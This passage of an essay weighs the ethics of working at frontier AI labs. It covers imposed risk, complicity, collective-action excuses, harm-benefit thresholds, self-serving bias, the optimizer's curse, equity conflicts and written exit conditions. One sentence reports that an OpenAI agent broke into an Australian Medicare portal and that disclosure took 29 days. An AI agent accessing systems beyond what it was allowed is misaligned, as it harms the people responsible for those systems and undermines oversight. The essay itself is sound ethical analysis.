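Many critics think the labs do wrong even if no catastrophe ever happens, because they expose everyone alive to a risk of death without asking. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. Carlsmith himself agrees that private companies shouldn't have the power to expose all of humanity to such a danger.

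Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking permission, so lack of consent can't be the whole objection. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving arguably meets this condition because the risk from each driver is tiny, most people benefit from cars, and the law requires licences and insurance. The risk from the labs is enormous if Carlsmith is anywhere near right, and it is one-sided, because a farmer in Malawi doesn't expose OpenAI's staff to any comparable risk.

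A defender of the labs could answer that the farmer might gain a lot from AI, for instance through better medicine, and never consented to going without it. Carlsmith takes these benefits seriously but doesn't think they currently justify developing superintelligence. He thinks even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while people learned to make it safer. The only viable justification he sees is that somebody else will otherwise build it. He notes that people can misuse this argument too, for example by adding that they want to be part of the action.

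If the company does wrong by imposing the risk, an employee who reduces it doesn't obviously share in the wrong. A firm might store fireworks in a warehouse on a crowded street without asking the residents, and hire an engineer to install sprinklers. The residents can complain about the firm, but the engineer has only made them safer. However, if the council would have closed the warehouse without the sprinklers, the engineer has helped to keep the fireworks there.

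Safety work at a lab can increase risk if it leads the company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a new model carries an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, and a safety team reduces this to 4 percent. If the company would have released the model anyway, the team has halved the risk. But if it would have waited until the model was safe, the team's work has exposed everyone to a 4 percent risk they would otherwise have avoided, and the job fails the test of lowering risk. Most real cases are somewhere in between, because a delay might also let a more careless rival go first.

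The captives begged Jim to accept the captain's offer, and most people at risk from AI would presumably want a safety researcher at a lab that was going to build the technology regardless. This suggests that a researcher who lowers everyone's risk doesn't wrong them by taking the job, though it isn't real consent and doesn't excuse the company. The same people would probably want the researcher to tell them about the danger, so a researcher who helps to hide it can't appeal to their wishes in the same way.

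A capabilities researcher would find it harder to appeal to them, because the researcher would be asking people to accept more risk now in the hope that a careful company will reduce it later.

### When many people choose at once

A worried employee can nearly always say that the race would continue without them. Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this excuse and several similar ones in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*. He observed that most people aren't inclined to take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, but that it is very hard to refute, especially for anyone who thinks only consequences matter.

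Glover separated it from the excuse that one person's share of the harm is too small to count. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who each eat one villager's lunch. The following week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one baked bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit goes home believing that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), this example convinced Glover of what he called the Principle of Divisibility, which holds that when a hundred people together cause a harm of this kind, each has caused a hundredth of it, whether or not anyone can detect that hundredth.

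The principle applies well to acceleration. On the invented figures from earlier, a capabilities researcher who is one of 500 equal contributors adds 10 units of risk, or one chance in 100,000. Nobody will ever detect an increase that small, but with eight billion people alive, it amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

Some harms happen all at once rather than gradually. A government might ignore a hundred experts who want a halt, then act when one more joins them. Kagan (2011) argued that when no individual seems to make a difference, consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, should consider their chance of crossing the threshold if they don't know where it lies. If a butcher orders another 25 chickens after every 25th sale, a customer has a one in 25 chance of triggering the order, so buying one chicken causes one extra death on average.

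Neither argument fully answers the objection that "someone else will". If another bandit would replace any who stayed at home, staying at home wouldn't save any beans. Glover's reply to such cases was partly about side effects. As Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains, he noticed that an action that seems to make no difference can influence other people, who influence others in turn. He wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A researcher who declines a job and says why may therefore have some effect even if the lab fills the post. But this effect is part of the risk calculation, and for most people it is probably small.

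Glover also considered fairness. He thought that someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, whereas someone who doesn't bother to vote burdens nobody. But failing to do your part can be unfair even when it burdens nobody, according to Pomona College's notes. If hundreds of worried engineers turn down well-paid capabilities jobs to slow the race, an engineer who accepts one on the grounds that a single exception won't matter is taking advantage of their restraint.

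### Quitting "for decision theory reasons"

In the September 2025 discussion, the Anthropic capabilities researcher who would welcome a moratorium wrote that they would probably quit "for decision theory reasons" if large fractions of people at other labs felt similarly. They stayed because they didn't think any meaningful group elsewhere was making decisions in anything like the same way.

The reasoning starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each participant does better by racing whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if they all race. Suppose that 400 worried capabilities researchers at rival labs each reduce existential risk by 1 unit by staying, as long as the race continues. If all 400 left, the race would slow enough to reduce the risk by 1,000 units. Anyone who leaves alone loses 1 unit of good, so each of them decides to stay. If they had all left, they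 would have gained 1,000 units and lost 400, which is an improvement of 600. (These numbers are invented.)

On the usual theory of rational choice, a person should consider only what their own decision causes, and one researcher's resignation doesn't cause the other 399 to resign. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this is a mistake when people reason alike, because whatever one of them concludes, the rest will probably conclude too. On this view, each should choose as if choosing for the whole group. But the group has to be large enough. If only 100 of the researchers reason this way and their departure slows nothing, they have given up 100 units of good for no benefit.

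The Anthropic researcher used the term "defect-bot" for a player who keeps racing regardless, after the programs in computer tournaments that always betray their opponents. Carlsmith makes the same point about companies when he considers the argument that Anthropic should drop out because it would want every lab to do so. He answers that some competitors say they will charge ahead no matter what anyone else does. You can't infer their choices from Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't act as if it were choosing for them.

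This was a reasonable answer in 2025, but it has become slightly weaker since. "Pacing the Frontier" showed that many employees at rival labs share at least some of the researcher's worries, though agreeing with a letter is very different from being about to resign. Employees who suspect that enough of their counterparts feel the same way could find out by each promising to leave on the condition that a certain number of others make the same promise, which would avoid most of the downside of resigning alone.

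In a footnote to his post about joining Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that working at a harmful institution may be deontologically wrong, meaning that it breaks a moral rule, even if it has good consequences. It may also conflict with the policy a person would have chosen before knowing which position they would end up in. He left these questions open and relied on a reasonably strong intuition that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to be there. An intuition about people you know and admire is weak evidence, but he used it only to argue that a company's harmfulness doesn't by itself rule out working there.

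### How much good is enough

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in 2017, offers practical advice based on this kind of philosophy. The organisation thinks it is a mistake, in the vast majority of cases, to take a job that directly does serious harm, even if the benefits seem greater than the harm. It compares this to killing one person to give their organs to five others. It also cites a survey of 931 philosophers in which only 23.6 percent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. Even someone convinced that only results matter should therefore allow for the chance of being wrong.

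It does allow exceptions. It gives a rough impression of the literature, in which many people think harming someone or violating their rights becomes permissible when the benefits are about 100 times larger than the harm. People who care mostly about consequences might accept 10 times, and those with stricter views might require more than 1,000. The required ratio is much lower, perhaps two to five times, if the harm is only a side effect and not the means of doing good. Consent also lowers it, whereas exploiting people or treating them unjustly counts against the job.

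The Petrie-Flom Center (2013) illustrates why doing slightly more good than harm isn't enough to make an act right. It doesn't seem right to bomb a military target if this would kill 100 civilians and save 101 others, even if nobody intends the deaths. Similarly, it might be wrong to take a harmful job in finance to donate the salary if the good from the donations would only slightly outweigh the harm.

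The worked example shows how much depends on the method of counting:

| What the candidate counts | Benefit | Harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything they do in the post | 6 | 2 | 3 to 1 |
| Only what the next hire would not have done | 1 | 0 | No added harm |
| Only the added benefit, but all the harm | 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |

Someone could have a principled reason for using the last row, though it may look unfair. They might think that people are responsible for all the harm they do, even if somebody else would have done it, but can't take credit for good that would have happened anyway. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, saying there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if it would get done either way. On the strictest version of this view, the candidate should refuse a job that passes the risk test. If the lab would otherwise leave the post empty, all 6 units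 of benefit count and the ratio is 3 to 1 by every method. Taking a role that the lab can't otherwise fill is therefore more useful and easier to justify morally.

A ratio of 3 to 1 is enough only if the harm is a side effect. It seems to be one for a safety researcher, who would gladly do the same work without speeding anything up. The capabilities researcher at Anthropic wants the company to have more influence, which it gets by building more powerful models. Because their plan for doing good depends on getting ahead of competitors, and Anthropic can't easily do that without going faster, it is harder to call the lost time a side effect, even though it doesn't in itself help the company.

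The thresholds are rough, and 80,000 Hours doesn't claim otherwise. Applying them requires knowing how large the benefits and harms are, and no lab employee knows that. Their main use is to show that a job that barely passes the risk test is morally doubtful on many views, while one that does a great deal of good and little harm is acceptable on nearly all of them.

### Ordinary conduct that leaves the risk unchanged

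Suppose the lab won't let its researchers criticise the race in interviews, but joining is still worth exactly 1 unit because the next hire would obey the same rule. For a consistent utilitarian, that value alone decides whether to join, so Nanda is right that discovering the rule shouldn't change the decision.

Williams would ask what the rule requires the candidate to do. A researcher who has spent years trying to tell the public the truth about AI might betray that commitment by sitting through a cheerful interview, even if the next hire would have been just as cheerful. A researcher who has never wanted to speak in public doesn't have this reason to refuse the rule.

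Kutz would mainly ask whether the researcher takes part in misleading people. A researcher who gives interviews and lets listeners believe that the scientists have things under control is taking part in the company's publicity, however little difference the interviews make. That isn't true of someone who gives no interviews, even if the company is glad of their silence. Nanda's practice of saying only true things and avoiding certain subjects is somewhere between the two. It would be easier to defend if he told listeners that he was avoiding some subjects.

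Lepora and Goodin could agree that such a researcher is complicit and still think the job worthwhile, because a few misleading interviews are a small wrong compared with the good the research might do. The rule would still matter, even though it leaves the risk unchanged, but rarely enough to change the decision. Glover's bandit example makes the researcher's conduct look a little worse. If a thousand researchers keep quiet and the public is left with a false picture, each is responsible for a thousandth of that, and none can excuse their silence by saying that one more voice would have gone unnoticed.

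The objection about consent applies most directly to conduct that hides danger. People can't agree to a risk, or vote to stop it, if the company hides it from them. When OpenAI took 29 days to tell the Australian government that its agent had broken into a Medicare portal, it left the people responsible for the portal unable to protect it. That would be wrong even if nobody was harmed in that time. A lab that keeps its product plans secret from competitors doesn't deprive anyone of anything comparable.

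80,000 Hours would set a similar limit. Its examples of what to refuse in a career include withholding important negative information to strengthen a pitch for an idea, and covering up unethical behaviour by someone who does important work. Both are fairly common in business, where Carr would have treated much concealment as part of the game.

An employee can often refuse to take part in such conduct without refusing the job. A researcher who isn't allowed to speak honestly in interviews can stop giving them and carry on with research that makes everyone safer. OpenAI's old exit agreements were worse in this respect, because employees had to decide whether to sign when they were leaving, too late to turn the job down.

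## Whether employees can trust their own estimate

Someone who applies the risk test to their own job offer has a lot to gain from concluding that the job passes. In late 2025, a reader of Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic put the company's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. A lab job also brings status and interesting colleagues.

The estimate could go wrong in three ways. The candidate might overrate the job because they want it (bias). They might judge it correctly at first, then stop noticing the harm after a few years among people who approve of the company (drift). And even if every candidate were honest and level-headed, those who happened to overestimate their effect would be the most likely to join (selection).

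### Bias when deciding to join

People's judgements of what is true or fair tend to favour whatever benefits them, which psychologists call self-serving bias. In a 1954 study, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a bad-tempered football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted more fouls by the other team than that team's own supporters did.

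The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein studied the bias with several colleagues by staging a lawsuit. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), one person played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and another played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in pretend legal fees. If they never agreed, the driver had to pay the $30,560 that a judge had awarded after reading the same material. Before negotiating, each person guessed the judge's award and could earn a small bonus for coming close.

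*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an experiment in which some participants learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. The idea was that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Across several experiments with this case, plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice those of defendants.

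A researcher who already has an offer when they start reading about the ethics of lab work is like someone who knew their role from the start. Reaching a view before applying would be better. Carlsmith had published many of his core views on AI before he joined Anthropic, so he and his readers can check his later opinions against them.

The evidence for this advice is weaker than it once looked. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role early were again less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller, and the statistical analysis mostly favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still counted the replication as a success because the effect was in the same direction as in the original. Forming a view early takes little effort, so it's worth doing even if the benefit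 is small.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students. It asked students in 23 of the pairs to write down the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award.

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs who listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

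This is a large improvement from a few minutes' writing, but the study was small. The instructions also told students that a judge's ruling often disappoints people, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

In earlier work, Babcock and Loewenstein found that only telling people about the bias had no effect. People expected their opponent to have it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. So a candidate who has read about conflicts of interest and feels sure of being the exception shouldn't rely much on that feeling. They would do better to write out the best case that the job does harm, for instance that nobody senior will listen to them and that their research will mostly help sell the product.

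The students in the courtroom exercise were opponents arguing over money, whereas a candidate who fears AI will also die if the worst happens, and so has good reason to want the right answer. But other findings suggest that the bias could be worse at a lab. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found in experiments on strikes that more background information about the dispute made people's judgements more biased, and the effect of one job on the chance of human extinction has a very complicated background. Babcock and colleagues also thought that litigants would need to lose many cases before they blamed their own judgement instead of the judge, and a lab employee never gets a ruling on whether their estimate was right.

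### Selection and the optimizer's curse

Suppose that candidates are as likely to underestimate their effect as to overestimate it. Those who overestimate it are more likely to accept the job, so the people who end up at the lab will have overestimated their effect on average, even if none of them fooled themselves. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and it affects anyone who uses uncertain estimates to pick the best option.

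The correction is to move the estimate towards the average for jobs of that kind, and to move it further when the estimate is less reliable. If true effects and errors both follow a bell curve, the formula is:

> corrected estimate = average + weight × (estimate − average)
>
> weight = (spread of true effects)² ÷ [(spread of true effects)² + (spread of errors)²]

"Spread" here means the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such jobs have an average effect of 0 units with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, so a candidate who estimates +1 should expect only +0.2.

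| Average effect of such jobs | Spread of errors | Estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +1 | +0.2 |
| −0.3 | 2 | +1 | −0.04 |
| +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |

In the top row's case, if everyone with a positive estimate took the job, they would believe they were doing 1.8 units of good on average. They would actually be doing about 0.36, and roughly 35 percent of them would be doing harm.

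With an average of −0.3, the candidate fails the risk test and would need an estimate above +1.2 to pass. The result therefore depends heavily on the average, and people average over different groups of jobs. Someone who thinks lab work generally speeds up a dangerous race might use −0.3 or worse. A safety researcher can fairly reply that the right comparison is with other safety researchers, whose average might be +1, in which case the estimate needs no correction. But a candidate who believes this should have a reason other than their own hopes for the job, and nobody has measured the average for any group.

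Correcting for the curse can also change which job looks best. In the worked example, the lab job was estimated at +1 and outside post B at +0.7. Suppose that both kinds of job average 0, but that post B's effect is easier to predict, so estimates of it err by only 0.5. Post B's corrected value is then 0.56, above the lab job's 0.2. If both jobs' effects are equally hard to predict, the lab job stays ahead.

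It also makes ordinary corporate conduct matter more than Nanda's argument allows. A media rule that does 0.3 units of net harm is a modest drawback in a job worth +1, but it outweighs everything else in a job worth +0.2. (The figure for the rule's harm is an estimate too, and may need a correction of its own.)

More opinions can help with this problem. If four people judge the job independently and their estimates average +1, the error of that average is 1 instead of 2, and the corrected value rises from +0.2 to +0.5. Four colleagues who learned about AI risk from the same blog aren't independent. People already at the lab are also a poor choice. 80,000 Hours says most of them will be honest about the good their work does, but warns that "they are selected for their belief in the company's decisions".

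Departures strengthen this selection. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment and superalignment teams for three years, recalls in *Principles for the AGI Race* a discussion in which he and several others urged the company to promise never to release a model that was still at one of the two highest levels of danger in its safety framework. OpenAI made the promise. But many, perhaps all, of the people who had spoken up later left, so a candidate who asked around at the company afterwards would have heard fewer doubts.

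### How views change after joining

Drift can begin before the first day. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety roles try out for other roles instead. Employees then make new friends, move into bigger flats and are promised shares that they receive only if they stay. 80,000 Hours says the money keeps some people from leaving as soon as they think they should.

The gradual loss of independence that Bagiński and Buteau warn about can end with an employee who still thinks of themselves as one of the few good people there. They stay and do what little they can because they believe someone worse would replace them. This reasoning is hard to argue with because the next hire might be worse. But it leaves out what the employee could do at another organisation, and they may have stopped looking at alternatives years ago.

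Colleagues may influence employees more than money does. One Anthropic employee wrote that the value of their company shares had almost no effect on their thinking, but admitted to other pressures, including friends at work, a secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. 80,000 Hours thinks employees are unlikely to reverse their views completely, because the leading companies are also at least somewhat worried about the risks. It still advises employees to keep friends outside the company, so that they don't only talk to people whose incomes depend on its success.

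### Questions and principles

Bagiński and Buteau suggest that anyone planning to do good from inside a lab should ask how surprised they would be to end up quitting and regretting that they joined, or just getting along and pushing less hard than they had meant to. They also ask how surprised the person would be if their words failed to steer the company. Like the students' list of weaknesses, these questions make people imagine the plan failing.

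Most honest people would answer "not very surprised", which doesn't tell them what to do. It helps to express the answer as a probability. If the candidate thinks there is a 60 percent chance of doing 2 units of good and a 40 percent chance of just getting along and doing 1.5 units of harm, the job's expected value is 1.2 − 0.6 = +0.6, less than post B's. Bagiński and Buteau think a seemingly helpful position at a harmful company is an effective lure for ambitious people who want to do good. They also tell candidates to ask people whose judgement they trust to criticise the plan as hard as they can.

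Saunders prefers principles to case-by-case calculation, because someone who is wrong about the world, or whose thinking the job has corrupted, will also get the calculation wrong. He sometimes imagined himself as a 1940s physicist joining the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. He likes to think he would have resigned, as Joseph Rotblat did, once it was clear that Hitler wouldn't get one.

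His eight principles are mostly about how companies and governments should behave in a race, but several also work for one employee:

- Involve people who have no conflict of interest. Saunders thinks that even those who have worked hard to make a system safe can't be trusted to think critically about what might go wrong with it.
- Demand a wide margin. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the costs don't justify a serious risk to other people. Ten times might, if you are confident that your figures aren't wrong by a factor of ten.
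- Write down in advance the conditions under which you would stop racing, and have a plan for actually stopping.
- Notice when you can no longer keep to your principles. The warning signs include being kept in the dark, being isolated from power, and seeing bad decisions that nobody corrects. Saunders thinks the safest default is then to leave.

He followed the last of these himself. He had proposed ideas to OpenAI's leaders and felt that they ignored him, and he lost trust in them after the board crisis of November 2023. He had planned to leave quietly, to avoid making trouble for colleagues who still thought it worth staying, but the company's exit agreement destroyed his remaining trust.

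Drift weakens Saunders's warning signs because it affects how people read them. Someone who has come to admire the company's managers will see fewer bad decisions, and may be relieved not to be invited to a meeting. Saunders found a partial answer when he wrote out his principles before reading Anthropic's position on SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety. He was glad he had, because he could see clearly where the two conflicted. His default is also a problem if everyone follows it, since the people who notice the warning signs leave and those who don't remain.

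### Whether to refuse shares

Carlsmith's post started a debate about equity, the shares that make up a large part of pay at many labs. One reader asked why he was comfortable accepting equity. He was going to help decide how Claude should behave, and might one day have to conclude that releasing a model was unsafe, a conclusion that could cost him a lot of money.

The Anthropic employee with shares replied that they had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and couldn't remember ever thinking about their equity while doing so. Someone else objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The finding that litigants thought they were immune supports the objection, though it doesn't show that this employee is wrong.

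The employee had also signed a binding pledge to give half of the shares to charity, and Anthropic would match the donation. A pledge like this removes much of the selfish motive, but the donor still wants the share price to rise. Anthropic gives some early employees a three-to-one match, so every dollar their pledged shares lose could cost the charities four. Someone who cares deeply about those charities might find it harder to support an expensive delay than someone who planned to spend the money on themselves.

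Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He decided to accept the equity for now, partly because he could donate some of it and partly for his own freedom and his family, and to reconsider once he knew the job better. In the meantime he would try to live so that he could comfortably afford both to leave and to see Anthropic's shares and the rest of the AI industry lose value. He pointed out that a cash salary can also make people reluctant to annoy their employer.

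He also considered what the general rule should be. If only safety staff had to give up their equity, capabilities jobs would pay far more, and some good researchers would take those instead. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid this. They would still depend on their salary, but a safety decision that halved the company's value would no longer halve their savings. This seems the best option for people who judge whether models are safe, though an individual candidate can only ask for it.

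Some participants cared more about how an employee's equity looks to outsiders. The public can more easily believe a warning from someone with no financial stake. Inside the company, equity may make an employee more persuasive, since they would share any loss they ask colleagues to accept.

### Writing an exit condition

80,000 Hours advises lab employees to be ready to quit, and to keep asking themselves whether they still could. That is good advice, but someone can be ready for ten years without ever thinking it is time to go. An exit condition is a specific event that an employee has decided in advance will make them leave.

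Carlsmith came close to setting a condition for leaving when he said that being unable to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to go. This is more than most people commit to, but it depends on what he wants to write, which could change along with his views. If he gradually lost interest in criticising AI companies, the condition would never be met.

Media restrictions show why the wording matters. "I'll leave if the company stops me speaking honestly" sounds firm, but a company that starts with a warning and later stops approving interviews, as Nanda expects, may never do anything so definite. The researcher might also learn to avoid the subject, so that the company never had to refuse anything. A better version for someone who wants every lab to stop would be:

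> By 31 January 2027 I will ask for permission to say in an interview that I would prefer all the labs to stop. If I don't have permission in writing by 30 April, I will give notice by 31 May. Priya, who works at a university, has a copy of this and will ring me on 1 May.

Anyone can see whether the permission has arrived, so the researcher doesn't have to judge whether the company is being reasonable. An endless delay counts as a refusal. The January date makes the researcher test the rule. Priya's involvement makes it awkward for the researcher to reinterpret the condition in April, and Priya doesn't need confidential information to check whether it has been met.

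The dates shouldn't fall just after the next batch of shares arrives, because there will always be another batch. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares were due.

Nanda presumably wouldn't sign this note, because he doesn't think losing permission to give interviews is a good reason to leave. A researcher who agrees with him could choose a more serious event, such as a manager removing them from safety reviews within six months of an interview the company had approved. They could also keep the event and choose a milder response, such as giving no more interviews at all, so that they at least don't help mislead anyone. They should pick the point at which their next best job would become better, and do so before they have years of friendships to lose.

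A fixed rule can also make the researcher leave at the wrong time. If 30 April falls during a crisis and the researcher runs the monitor that everyone depends on, leaving could raise the risk. The note could allow one three-month postponement if Priya agrees. The researcher would then have to persuade someone outside the company that staying is right, which is much harder than persuading themselves.

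### Outsiders' biases and honest learning

Lab employees can answer that their critics are no more neutral than they are. Someone who has spent fifteen years warning about AI would find it painful to learn that the labs were doing a decent job, and might lose donors and friends by saying so. In the football study, both sides miscounted the fouls. One participant in the equity debate accepted that pessimists face social pressures too, but thought it reasonable to hold people more accountable when their company's product has double-digit odds of destroying the world.

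Because of the optimizer's curse, people who decline lab jobs have probably overestimated the harm they would have done, just as people who join have overestimated the good. If lab jobs have no effect on average, a candidate who estimates −1 and declines should expect the true figure to be only −0.2.

A biased opinion can also be true. Nanda may simply disagree with his critics, and he knows far more than they do about how decisions get made at Google DeepMind. An employee who grows less worried after two years may have seen effective safety measures that outsiders never hear about. Carlsmith refused to promise that he would learn nothing from his new colleagues, because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. 80,000 Hours agrees that colleagues can improve someone's beliefs with good arguments.

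Learning from the job and drifting toward colleagues' views can feel the same, but a written record helps to tell them apart. Before joining, a researcher could write down what they expect to find and what would make them more or less worried. If they have changed their mind two years later, they should be able to name the evidence, and a well-informed friend who doesn't work there should find it at least somewhat persuasive. A researcher who has become more relaxed about everything, including risks for which the evidence got worse, has probably drifted. Saunders and Kokotajlo, by contrast, both trusted OpenAI less after working there, and nobody suggests that their colleagues persuaded them to.
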